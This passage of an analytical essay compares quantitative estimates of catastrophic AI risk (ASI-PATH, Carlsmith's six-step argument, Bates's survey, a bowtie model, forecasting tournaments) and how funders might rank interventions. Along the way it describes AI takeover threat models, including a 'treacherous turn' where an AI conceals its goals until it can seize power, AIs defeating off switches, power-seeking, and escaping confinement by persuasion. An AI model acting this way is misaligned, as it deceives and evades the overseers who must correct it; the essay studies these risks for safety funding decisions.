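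The simplest way to combine beta distributions is to add the records. If one expert says 2 in 10 and another says 30 in 50, the total is 32 in 60, or 53%. If the analyst trusts the second expert half as much, that record shrinks to 15 in 25 and the total becomes 17 in 35, or 49%. One way to set the weights is to test the experts on questions whose answers the analyst already knows.

Barrett and Baum caution that it is sometimes better not to combine experts' answers. If two experts disagree because they make different basic assumptions, an average hides the disagreement, and the analyst learns more by finding out which inputs most affect the result and showing how it changes as they vary.

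### Bostrom and Goertzel in ASI-PATH

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses a published dispute between Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel to assign probabilities in the ASI-PATH model. The dispute is relevant to three of the model's six conditions.

Bostrom worries that containment could fail through a "treacherous turn". An AI of middling intelligence realizes that people would reprogram it if they knew its real goals, so it cooperates until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel doubts that an AI could manage this, since "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". He expects such an AI to misbehave visibly before it learns to deceive, which would give people time to correct it or shut it down.

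On human attempts at goal safety, Bostrom argues that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, is easier to build into an AI than human values are. Goertzel thinks that human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but that systems that already learn complex things could learn them.

They also differ on whether an ASI would make its own goals safe. Bostrom argues that an AI would protect its existing goals, because a future self with other goals would not pursue them. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same abstract values, though he concedes that people might find some of them abhorrent.

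Baum and colleagues based the probabilities in the table on their reading of Bostrom's and Goertzel's positions. They weighted Bostrom's position by how much they agree with it and gave the remaining weight to Goertzel's.

| Condition | If Bostrom is right | If Goertzel is right | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
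| The AI fails to make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 |

Bostrom's column multiplies to 0.51 and Goertzel's to 0.10. With the weights, containment fails with probability 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.51. The same calculation gives 0.55 for the second condition and 0.905 for the third, so the risk is

0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 ≈ 0.25

Baum and colleagues point out that even 0.10 is an extremely high probability for a major catastrophe, so on their reading both experts see a large risk.

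They warn that they set the other three conditions to 1 without justification and that a seed AI is by no means certain, so 0.25 is probably too high. They also assume that one expert or the other is right on each point, although both could be wrong. They made the estimates with little effort, "largely for illustration and discussion purposes", and say that some could be off by several orders of magnitude. The values also depend on the case, for example on how hard the developers try to make the AI's goals safe.

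Baum and colleagues gave the treacherous turn a weight of only 0.1, partly because the AIs of 2017 could recognize faces but were nowhere near able to outwit people with lies. Researchers have since reported signs of deception in advanced models, which weakens that reason. But raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.9 lifts the risk only from 0.25 to 0.29, because they put the two experts just ten percentage points apart on containment. They kept the gap small because judging an AI's values is only one part of containing it.

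### What the averaging hides

Baum and colleagues also try equal weights, which give 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.725 ≈ 0.26. But if the foundation thinks Bostrom and Goertzel are equally likely to be right overall, its estimate of the risk should be the average of 0.51 and 0.10, which is about 0.31.

The results differ because averaging each condition separately mixes the two views. It counts every combination, including worlds in which Bostrom is right about containment and Goertzel is right about goals.

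| Right about containment | Right about human attempts at safe goals | Right about the AI's own goals | Risk | Weight given by Baum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Bostrom | Bostrom | 0.51 | 2.7% |
| Bostrom | Bostrom | Goertzel | 0.27 | 0.3% |
| Bostrom | Goertzel | Bostrom | 0.23 | 6.3% |
| Bostrom | Goertzel | Goertzel | 0.12 | 0.7% |
| Goertzel | Bostrom | Bostrom | 0.43 | 24.3% |
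| Goertzel | Bostrom | Goertzel | 0.23 | 2.7% |
| Goertzel | Goertzel | Bostrom | 0.19 | 56.7% |
| Goertzel | Goertzel | Goertzel | 0.10 | 6.3% |

Only 9% of the weight falls on a view that either man holds. This is legitimate if the three disputes are separate, since someone can find Goertzel convincing on deception and Bostrom convincing on stable goals. It is a mistake if the disputes share a root. If both men's opinions depend on how much an AI's mind would resemble a human one, then evidence that Bostrom is right about one condition should raise his weight on the others. For two conditions, the general rule is

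average of the product = product of the averages + covariance

The covariance is positive when the two probabilities tend to be high together, and the error from ignoring it grows with the number of steps. If one analyst gives each of six conditions a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.5, the average of their final answers is 27%. Averaging their probabilities for each condition before multiplying gives only 0.7⁶, or 12%.

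### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. It covers a wider class of systems than ASI, namely those that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that make plans with an understanding of what power would let them do. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

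| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.054 |
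| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The overall probability is about 5%. The summary *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument* gives 40% for disempowerment, while the thesis chapter discussed earlier gives 50%, which is why the chapter's figures multiplied to 6.4%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers the number much too low. Some critics argue that splitting a claim into many steps and multiplying their probabilities makes almost anything look unlikely, and call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

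Multiplying the probabilities is correct because each is conditional on the earlier steps. The problem is the inputs, partly because people condition badly. To estimate the fifth step, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which powerful systems exist, alignment has proved hard and some systems are already seeking power. Such a world would probably look more dangerous than ours in other ways. A forecaster who does not fully imagine it will say 0.7 when the right answer is 0.9, and six such errors lower the estimated risk from 53% to 12%.

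Many people also avoid answers near 0 or 1, and the direction of the resulting error depends on how the question is worded. Someone who gives 0.7 to each of six steps needed for catastrophe gets a risk of 12%, but the same answers give a risk of 88% if the six steps are needed for survival.

A catastrophe may also be possible without one of the model's steps. Suppose that aligned systems are not much harder to build than misaligned ones, but careless developers still cause a catastrophe in 5% of such cases. That adds 0.52 × 0.6 × 0.05, or 1.6 percentage points, to Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1%. This is the most serious of the three problems for the foundation, because it can distort the ranking of interventions as well as the estimated size of the risk.

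Carlsmith replies that leaving a claim whole can mislead too, because it can hide how many things must be true at once. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer steps, in both positive and negative form, but he admits that this does not deal with catastrophes in which one of his premises is false. Comparing several versions seems the right response, because an estimate that changes a great deal when two steps are merged depends heavily on the argument's wording.

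### When uncertainty spans orders of magnitude

Bates, whose background is in health economics, thinks estimates like Carlsmith's are too high, for a different reason. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a contest run by the grantmaker Future Fund, he asked 42 people interested in AI risk about Carlsmith's steps. He assumed that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which removed the first step, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people cause on purpose. Multiplying the typical answers gave a risk of 18.7%, but Bates's own headline figure is 1.6%.

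Bates got this result with a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used in 2018 to study why we see no aliens. For each question, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random, and then it multiplies the answers together. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of the runs and 50% or more in about 5% of them.

The results bunch at the low end because the answers are multiplied together. One low answer anywhere in the chain is enough to produce a low risk, and high answers cannot make up for it. For example, four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that result unchanged.

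This describes the distribution correctly, but the 1.6% is a misleading summary of it. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds: convert each simulated risk *p* to odds *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply them all, take the root, and convert back. The ordinary average of the same simulations is about 9.7%. (The 18.7% is higher still because the typical answers were also geometric means of odds, which exceed ordinary averages when most answers are near 100%.) When the inputs are independent, the ordinary average of a product equals the product of the ordinary averages, so uncertainty alone does not lower the expected risk at all. Two steps that are each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 show this:

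| Product of the two steps | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25% |
| 0.09 | 50% |
| 0.81 | 25% |

The most likely product is 0.09, but the average is 0.25, which is 0.5 × 0.5.

A funder needs the arithmetic mean of the possible risks. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, and a grant would halve it either way. The grant would remove either 0.5 or 25 percentage points of risk, an average of 12.75, which is half the arithmetic mean of 25.5%. The geometric mean of the odds gives a risk of 9.1%, and half of that is 4.6 points, so a funder who relied on it would undervalue the grant by almost a factor of three.

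Bates is more persuasive when he says that the spread should affect what funders do. If the risk is either tiny or enormous, it is worth paying to find out which. He thinks the most informative question is whether people could contain a system that tries to take over. His 14 self-described experts put the chance that containment would fail at 76%, while all respondents put it at 57%. This gap accounts for most of the difference between the groups' overall estimates.

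He also concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Like the separate averaging in Baum and colleagues, it combines one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about containment. If the steps in the two-step example above were perfectly correlated, the product would be 0.01 or 0.81 with equal chance, and the average would rise from 0.25 to 0.41. He also found only one suitable model, Carlsmith's, and ten reviews of it with different numbers. The model assumes a single AGI, so it leaves out the possibility that people contain the first one but fail to contain a later one.

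### A bowtie model of losing control

A bowtie diagram has one unwanted event in the middle, a fault tree of its causes on the left, and an event tree of its consequences on the right. A preprint from June 2026 uses one to estimate the probability that humans lose control over advanced AI by 2070. Each of six threats has a starting probability and two or three barriers, and each barrier has a probability of failing when it is needed.

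| Threat | Starting probability | All its barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45 | 1.62% |
| Power-seeking | 0.18 | 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.4 | 1.98% |
| Deception by a misaligned AI | 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 | 2.70% |
| People can no longer correct the AI's goals | 0.12 | 0.55 × 0.5 × 0.45 | 1.49% |
| The AI defeats the off switch | 0.14 | 0.65 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 2.18% |
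| Malicious use | 0.10 | 0.45 × 0.55 | 2.48% |

The contributions add up to about 12.4%. To allow for uncertainty, the study gives every input a low, a likely and a high value. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the result 1,000 times, each time drawing every input at random within its range. The median is 12.8%, and 90% of the results lie between 11.3% and 14.4%.

That interval is far too narrow to reflect the real uncertainty. The simulation draws every input separately, so high and low draws largely cancel out in each run. The total is 4.3% if every input is at the low end of the study's own ranges and 30% if every input is at the high end. The inputs could easily be wrong in the same direction, because they come from a small literature and several barriers appear more than once. For instance, alignment techniques protect against three of the six threats, so if they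 work less well than expected, all three threats are greater than estimated.

The inputs are also weak. According to the preprint's appendix, many of them are inferred values with "no direct quote" to support them. The failure rate for sandboxing (running an AI in a closed environment) rests partly on a forum page about experiments in which a person played the AI and tried to talk a guard into letting it out. Several other values come from Carlsmith or from surveys of experts, so the result's agreement with expert estimates is unsurprising and should not count as confirmation.

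The study appears to make an error in estimating how severe the consequences would be if humans lost control. It reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, but its formula already includes the probability of losing control. Without that factor, the inputs give about 14, which exceeds the scale because the formula adds up six overlapping consequences. The study's conclusion that measures to limit the damage would mostly work is therefore unsupported.

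The study also varies groups of inputs one at a time. Changing the starting probabilities moves the risk between 8.2% and 17.9%, and changing alignment techniques moves it between 11.5% and 14.1%. International governance and shutdown mechanisms have smaller effects, and access controls have the smallest. This order depends partly on how the diagram is drawn. Access controls appear under one threat and alignment techniques under three, so access controls might rank much higher in a diagram that divided malicious use into separate threats from states, terrorists and criminals.

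### How far apart the estimates are

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, regard a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute as the most elaborate and best-run forecasting exercise on existential risk. It took place in late 2022, before the release of GPT-4. Over several months, AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting events such as elections and wars, tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

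In the spring of 2023 the organizers ran a follow-up with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

| Group | Date | Outcome by 2100 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Late 2022 | Human extinction from AI | Median 0.38%, upper quartile 1% |
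| AI experts in the tournament | Late 2022 | Human extinction from AI | Median 3%, quartiles 0.25% and 12% |
| Sceptics in the follow-up | Spring 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | Median 0.12% |
| Worried group in the follow-up | Spring 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | Median 20% |
| Metaculus forecasters | March 2026 | Human extinction or near-extinction from AI | About 3% |

The organizers picked the follow-up's participants because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't measure how common either view is. It does show that eight weeks of argument can leave a large disagreement in place. Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was a test of whether AI systems can copy themselves and avoid deactivation, but the organizers expected its result to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point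 gap. The groups were much closer on the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low wellbeing. Much of the dispute may therefore be about how soon the danger would arrive, which matters to the foundation because a grant for slow, basic research looks better if the danger is a century away.

### Whether such numbers should inform policy

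The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use these probabilities at all. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for technology and politics. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which they think amounts to a guess on this subject.

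They think a good track record would not make the guess reliable. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster is worse. Someone who greatly exaggerates the probability of rare disasters can therefore have an excellent score. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk run high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it and because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can suffer an unlimited penalty.

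They conclude that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a probability estimate reasonable people can reject does not provide one. They would accept forecasts of nearer, more clearly defined events, such as AI's performance on tests or its effects on jobs.

The objection to false precision is right, and the bowtie study is a good example of the problem, but the policy conclusions drawn from the objection are less secure. As a reader of the essay pointed out, uncertainty affects both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, which is itself a claim about a probability that nobody can measure. Dropping the numbers would only make such claims vaguer, since "likely" and "negligible" mean different things to different people.

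Another reader raised a harder problem. Policymakers need to know what would happen without an intervention, but AI has no clear baseline because companies already try to make their systems controllable so they can sell them. This is a strong objection to a single p(doom), but a weaker one to a process model, where the baseline includes ordinary product safety and leaves out only the option under study.

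Ranking options also does not require absolute probabilities. The formula that compared research with audits used only the ratio of the probabilities of containment failure and unsafe goals. The ranking therefore stays the same if experts exaggerate both by a factor of three, but it may change if they exaggerate one much more than the other. Nobody has a track record that would show whether they do.

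Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to private use of the forecasts, so the foundation can use them to choose its grants. If it campaigned for a law, however, it would have to justify the law to people who reject its numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor think a policy should do good on balance even if the risk is negligible, and the first reader would add that it should also do good if the risk is high. Audits could meet the first condition by catching ordinary accidents, but it would be much harder for a long pause to meet it.

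## Comparing interventions within the model

People can agree on what to fund even if their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ fivefold. Using probabilities drawn from the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel, Baum and colleagues estimated the risk at 0.51 if Bostrom is right throughout and 0.10 if Goertzel is. Suppose that audits would reduce the probability of containment failure by a tenth, and that alignment research would reduce the probability that humans fail to make the AI's goals safe by a fifth.

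| | Risk on Bostrom's numbers | Risk on Goertzel's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Audits | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Alignment research | 0.41 | 0.08 |

Research removes twice as much risk as audits in both columns. Bostrom would expect either option to do about five times as much good as Goertzel would expect, but both would fund research.

### Proportional cuts in a chain of AND gates

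AND gates join the six main conditions of ASI-PATH, so the risk *R* is the product of their probabilities. If an intervention cuts the probability of one condition, *P*ᵢ, by a fraction *f* and leaves the others alone, then

new risk = *P*₁ × … × (1 − *f*) × *P*ᵢ × … × *P*₆ = (1 − *f*) × *R*

If an intervention cuts the probability of one step by some proportion, the total risk falls by the same proportion. The earlier formula for research against audits, (*C* × *g*) ÷ (*G* × *c*), contained the probabilities of containment failure and unsafe goals because *g* and *c* were falls in percentage points. If research instead cuts *G* by a fraction *f* and audits cut *C* by a fraction *h*, those probabilities cancel and the ratio of the benefits is *f* ÷ *h*.

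Halving the probability of a step therefore lowers the risk by the same amount whether that probability starts at 0.9 or 0.1. The reduction depends on the share of failures an option could prevent at each step, so funders have no reason to favor a step just because it looks most likely or because experts argue about it most. When two options act on different steps, the fractions of risk they leave multiply, so audits and research together would leave 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the risk, a cut of 28% rather than 30%.

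All of this assumes that an intervention cuts the probability of failure by a fixed proportion. This fits an audit that catches one in ten of the developers who would otherwise have failed, however many there are, but other interventions may work differently. Suppose that research halves the *odds* that humans fail to make the goals safe. On Bostrom's numbers the probability of failure is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, and halving the odds reduces it to 0.82, a cut of only 9%. On Goertzel's numbers it falls from 0.4 to 0.25, a cut of 37.5%. If audits cut containment failure by a fifth, audits are the better choice on Bostrom's numbers and research is better on Goertzel's. The foundation therefore has to ask experts what kind of effect an option has, as well as how large it is.

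### When the gate is an OR gate

Suppose an ASI could cause a catastrophe by two independent routes, with a probability of 0.30 through a commercial project and 0.05 through a secret military one. The total risk is 1 − (0.70 × 0.95) = 0.335. Halving the commercial risk brings the total down to 0.19, while halving the military risk brings it down only to 0.32. A second analyst who swaps the two probabilities has the same total and the opposite ranking, even though both analysts agree that each option halves its target. For routes joined by an OR gate,

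fall in risk = *f* × *P*ᵢ × probability that no other route leads to catastrophe

The size of each route now matters, so the likeliest route does have a claim on the money.

A company's safety plan often depends on several conditions that must all hold. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight such conditions for Google's plan of April 2025 and argues that the plan fails if any one of them is false. In the model, failure is therefore the output of an OR gate, and success the output of an AND gate. The proportional rule still applies, but to success rather than failure, so raising the probability of any one condition by a tenth raises the plan's chance of success by a tenth. However, if a condition is already likely, its probability can't rise by much.

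Suppose that seven of the eight conditions each hold with probability 0.95 and the eighth with probability 0.5, all conditional on the others, so the plan works with probability 0.35. Making one of the seven strong conditions certain raises this to 0.37, and making the weak one certain raises it to 0.70. The essay recommends looking for conditions that a company can meet in more than one way. Google's plan, for example, can still work if its developers align the AI that would help with later systems, or if misalignment in that AI turns out to be easy to spot. A second, independent way to meet the weak condition, also with probability 0.5, would raise that condition to 0.75 and the plan to 0.52, about nine times the gain from making a strong condition certain.

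### Interventions that act on several steps

In the pathway model's example of containment, better confinement lowered the probability of failure from 0.80 to 0.65, and review boards lowered it only to 0.70. Confinement looked better. But Barrett and Baum (2016) also connect review boards to every route to a seed AI. If the boards stopped all neuromorphic projects, as in the example of the two routes, the probability of a seed AI would fall from 0.68 to 0.60. The share of the risk that remains is then

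- **review boards:** (0.60 ÷ 0.68) × (0.70 ÷ 0.80) = 0.77
- **better confinement:** 0.65 ÷ 0.80 = 0.81

The boards come out ahead once the analyst counts both effects.

Side effects can also increase the risk. Suppose a safety research project cuts by a fifth the probability that humans fail to make the AI's goals safe, but also makes AI more capable and so makes a seed AI more likely. For someone who puts the probability of a seed AI at 0.9, it can rise by at most a ninth, to 1, so the risk still falls by at least 11%. For someone who puts it at 0.5, it might rise to 0.7, which would increase the risk by 12%. This side effect is therefore less of a concern for people who think superintelligence is nearly inevitable than for people who doubt it.

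If every effect were a fixed proportional change in a probability, people with different estimates would still agree on how the interventions compare, because the proportions would just multiply. Harms rarely take that form, since raising a probability of 0.9 by a quarter would take it above 1. It makes more sense to describe a harm as the share of successes it turns into failures. The total damage then depends on how many successes there would otherwise have been.

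### The confinement trade-off

Baum and colleagues raise a problem of this kind. Developers might confine an AI by disconnecting it from the internet and putting it in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. This makes it harder for an ASI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. But an AI may learn human values by observing how people make decisions and by taking guidance from human trainers, and strong confinement could limit both. Confinement would then lower the probability that containment fails but raise the probability that humans fail to make the AI's goals safe.

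Bostrom favours strong confinement and has proposed a single international project whose scientists would be physically isolated, with one vetted channel to the outside world. Goertzel criticizes this proposal and thinks an open project would be safer. Baum and colleagues suggest that the two men emphasize different steps, but did not estimate how much confinement would change either step, so they could not say who has the better case.

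Suppose, as an illustration, that confinement prevents a fifth of containment failures but spoils a quarter of the cases in which humans would have made the goals safe. On Goertzel's numbers, humans would have made the goals safe in 60% of cases. Confinement spoils a quarter of these, or 15% of all cases, so the probability that humans fail to make the goals safe rises from 0.40 to 0.55.

| | Bostrom's numbers | Goertzel's numbers | Weights of Baum and colleagues |
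|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 → 0.48 | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.51 → 0.41 |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | 0.90 → 0.925 | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.55 → 0.66 |
| The AI fails to make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.51 → 0.42 | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.254 → 0.245 |

Confinement lowers the risk by nearly a fifth under one man's assumptions and raises it by a tenth under the other's. With the weights that Baum and colleagues prefer, it makes almost no difference.

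A little algebra shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *a* be the share of containment failures that confinement prevents, *b* the share of goal-safety successes that it spoils, and *G* the probability that humans fail to make the goals safe without it. Confinement lowers the risk if

(1 − *a*) × (*G* + *b* × (1 − *G*)) < *G*

which rearranges to

*G* ÷ (1 − *G*) > *b* × (1 − *a*) ÷ *a*

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.25, the right-hand side is 1, so confinement helps only if *G* is above 0.5. The probability that containment fails does not appear in this condition. This is surprising, because whether an AI could deceive people sounds like the question that should decide whether to confine it. In this calculation, the answer affects how much confinement matters, but whether confinement helps depends on how hard it is to give an AI safe goals. Deception would also affect whether confinement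 helps if it changed *a*, for instance because a deceptive AI could talk its way out.

The table gives the value that *G* has to exceed for other assumed effects.

| Containment failures prevented | 10% of successes spoiled | 25% spoiled | 50% spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Bostrom's value of 0.9 is above every entry, so his support for confinement does not depend on estimating its effects correctly. Goertzel's 0.4 is above some entries and below others. Baum and colleagues suggest putting a large record of human decisions and ethical reflection inside the confinement, so that the AI could still learn from it. If confinement then spoiled fewer than one in six successes and prevented a fifth of containment failures, it would be the better choice under Goertzel's numbers.

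Developers can also choose how strong to make the confinement. If half-strength confinement had half of each effect, it would never be the best choice. On Goertzel's numbers it gives a risk of 0.107, compared with 0.100 for no confinement and 0.110 for full confinement, and on Bostrom's numbers full confinement is best. Partial confinement makes sense only if the first measures have an unusually large containment benefit relative to their harm to learning. For example, cutting the internet connection might achieve three quarters of the containment benefit with a quarter of the harm to learning, which would lower the risk on Goertzel's numbers to 0.093.

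The calculation assumes that confinement does not affect whether an AI improves its own goals. Goertzel and Pitt argue that an AI in contact with human minds is less likely to go in a bad direction as it modifies itself. If they are right, confinement has a third effect, which makes it look worse on every set of numbers. The fifth and the quarter are also invented. Researchers could perhaps roughly estimate the quarter by training similar AI systems with more and less human contact and comparing how they behave, although an ASI might not learn in the same way.

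### Depth and reach

The model so far follows one ASI project. Baum and colleagues leave the launch of several ASIs for later work. In that case, it may be necessary to avoid catastrophe from all of them, so an OR gate joins the projects. Suppose there are five independent projects, each with a 0.2 risk of causing a catastrophe.

| Measure | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67 |
| Make one project wholly safe | 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59 |
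| Halve the risk of two projects | 1 − (0.9² × 0.8³) = 0.59 |
| Halve the risk of three projects | 1 − (0.9³ × 0.8²) = 0.53 |
| Halve the risk of all five | 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 |

Making one of the five projects completely safe reduces existential risk by less than a third as much as halving the risk from every project. Cutting every project's risk by only 18% would achieve as much as making one completely safe. The foundation would have to make three of the five projects completely safe to do better than halving the risk from all of them.

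This favours policy over technical work, other things being equal, because a law can cover every developer in a country, while a technical team usually works with one company. A pause by all developers has the same advantage over a pause by one. But a law may not reach every project, and one that covers only two of the five does about as much as making one of them safe.

Technical work can also spread between companies. If a method made a project wholly safe and three companies adopted it, the total risk would fall to 0.36, lower than under the law that halves every risk. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay by the head of an AI policy think tank, argues that adoption is the weak point. It cites ratings by the organisation SaferAI, in which the best company scores 35% overall, while a company that adopted every good practice already in use in the industry would score 59%.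 These scores are not probabilities of avoiding catastrophe, but they suggest that spreading existing practices would help a good deal. The essay proposes a shared library of ready-made safety techniques, so that each company's safety team would not have to build its own.

The advantage of reach depends on two assumptions. The first is that the projects are about equally dangerous. Suppose instead that one project has a risk of 0.6 and the other four have a risk of 0.05 each. The total risk is still 0.67, but making the dangerous project completely safe now reduces it to 0.19, while halving the risk of all five projects reduces it only to 0.37.

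The calculation also assumes that every project runs to its end. Barrett and Baum (2016) describe scenarios in which the first AI to gain a strategic advantage keeps it, and note that this AI would have to be designed to stop the others. If the first project always shut the rest out, the total risk would be that project's 0.2. Halving every project's risk would reduce the total to 0.10. Making one project wholly safe would reduce it to 0 if that project came first and leave it at 0.2 otherwise. The foundation should then choose to make one project safe only if it has a better than even chance of picking the one that comes first, and with five equal projects its chance is one in five.

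### Dividing by cost

In a chain of AND gates, the overall risk *R* also cancels out when comparing cost-effectiveness. An option that cuts the risk by a proportion *f* has a benefit of *f* × *R*, so the foundation can rank options by *f* divided by cost, whatever it thinks *R* is. But *R* matters when the money could go to something outside the model. If $10 million buys a 1% proportional cut, it removes 0.51 percentage points of risk on Bostrom's numbers and 0.10 on Goertzel's. If the same money spent on pandemic prevention removed 0.3 points, that would be the better choice on Goertzel's numbers and the worse one on Bostrom's.

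For the five projects, a law that halves each project's risk lowers the total risk by 26 percentage points, while making one project completely safe lowers it by 8. But the foundation can buy only a chance of either. Suppose $10 million pays for either a campaign that raises the chance of passing the law from 30% to 34% or a technical grant with a 10% chance of making one project completely safe.

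| Option | Fall in risk if it succeeds | Added chance of success | Expected fall | Expected fall per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for the law | 26.3 points | 4% | 1.05 points | 0.11 points |
| Technical grant | 8.2 points | 10% | 0.82 points | 0.08 points |

The law's advantage has shrunk from threefold to about 1.3-fold. If the campaign added only 3 points to the chance of passing the law, or if the law covered three projects instead of five, the grant would be the better buy. A fault tree of superintelligence doesn't provide the 4% or the 10%, which are claims about politics and research. The comparison is about as sensitive to these figures as to the effect on the risk itself.

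The foundation pays for the campaign, but companies and governments would bear the cost of the law. Even a foundation that cares only about catastrophe has reason to consider that cost, because an expensive policy tends to have a lower chance of success. Barrett and Baum point out, for example, that the high cost of total relinquishment makes governments less likely to pursue it.

### Counting research years

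The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, commissioned one of the more explicit published comparisons of AI safety programmes. Its models cover programmes that bring students and professionals into the field, and measure their benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work by a research scientist of standard ability on adversarial robustness, the study of how AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. The models weight other work by the researcher's type and ability and the topic's relevance. A programme's benefit is the number of these years expected with it minus the number expected without it, and the models divide this benefit by the programme's cost.

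| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| A student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

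The social event scores about 6,000 times as well as the fellowship, a difference large enough that a funder should be suspicious of the inputs. Most of the assumptions in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* are second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought", which the modellers then adjusted to make them consistent and to reconcile differences between CAIS staff and outside practitioners. They had not discussed the values for the Atlas fellowship with key organizers.

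The weights also strongly affect the results. The models include a hypothetical competition that resembles the Trojan Detection Challenge but costs $15,000 less and covers a topic CAIS considers more relevant: how to make AI systems averse to gaining power. It scores 9,900 research years per $1 million, against 390 for the real one. The lower cost explains only a factor of 1.3. Nearly all the rest comes from the relevance weight, which is a judgement about which research matters rather than a measurement of results.

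In the models, research done a year from now is also worth 20% less than research done today, on the argument that early work shapes a young field. At that rate, one research year today is worth about six in eight years' time, roughly when a current undergraduate might finish a doctorate. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because it can use more advanced AI, would value one research year today the same as 0.23 of a research year then. The value of a student programme relative to a professional one differs by a factor of 26 between these two views.

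If each adjusted research year reduces the chance that goal safety fails by the same small proportion, counting research years ranks research programmes the same way for people with very different estimates of the risk. But the work of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders counts for nothing under this measure, so the foundation's campaign for audits would score zero. CAIS considered measuring programmes by their effect on existential risk, which would have allowed comparisons between research and policy, but this would have required strong assumptions about how research improves safety.

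### Asking leaders where the money should go

A looser method is to ask people in the field. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked 59 participants in a February 2026 summit how the field should shift its resources. On average they leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, though this lean came almost entirely from people who expect advanced AI later. They most wanted more investment in advocacy, policy and governance, and campaigns aimed at companies.

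The answers are about where the next dollar should go, so they already account for what others spend. A respondent could consider misaligned takeover the largest risk and still think it has enough funding. The respondents did not estimate how much any option would lower the risk, so the result gives their conclusions without the reasoning. Commenters noted that the participants were heavily selected for similar views, and that only some had taken the resource question to assume a fixed total, where any increase needed a matching cut. Agreement in such a group is weak evidence that policy work is a better use of money.

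### Takeover risk at different levels of effort

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025), who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, directly estimates the risk of an AI takeover for different amounts of political will. His estimates stop at takeover, which the 2016 version of ASI-PATH would not by itself count as a catastrophe.

| Plan | What happens |
|---|---|
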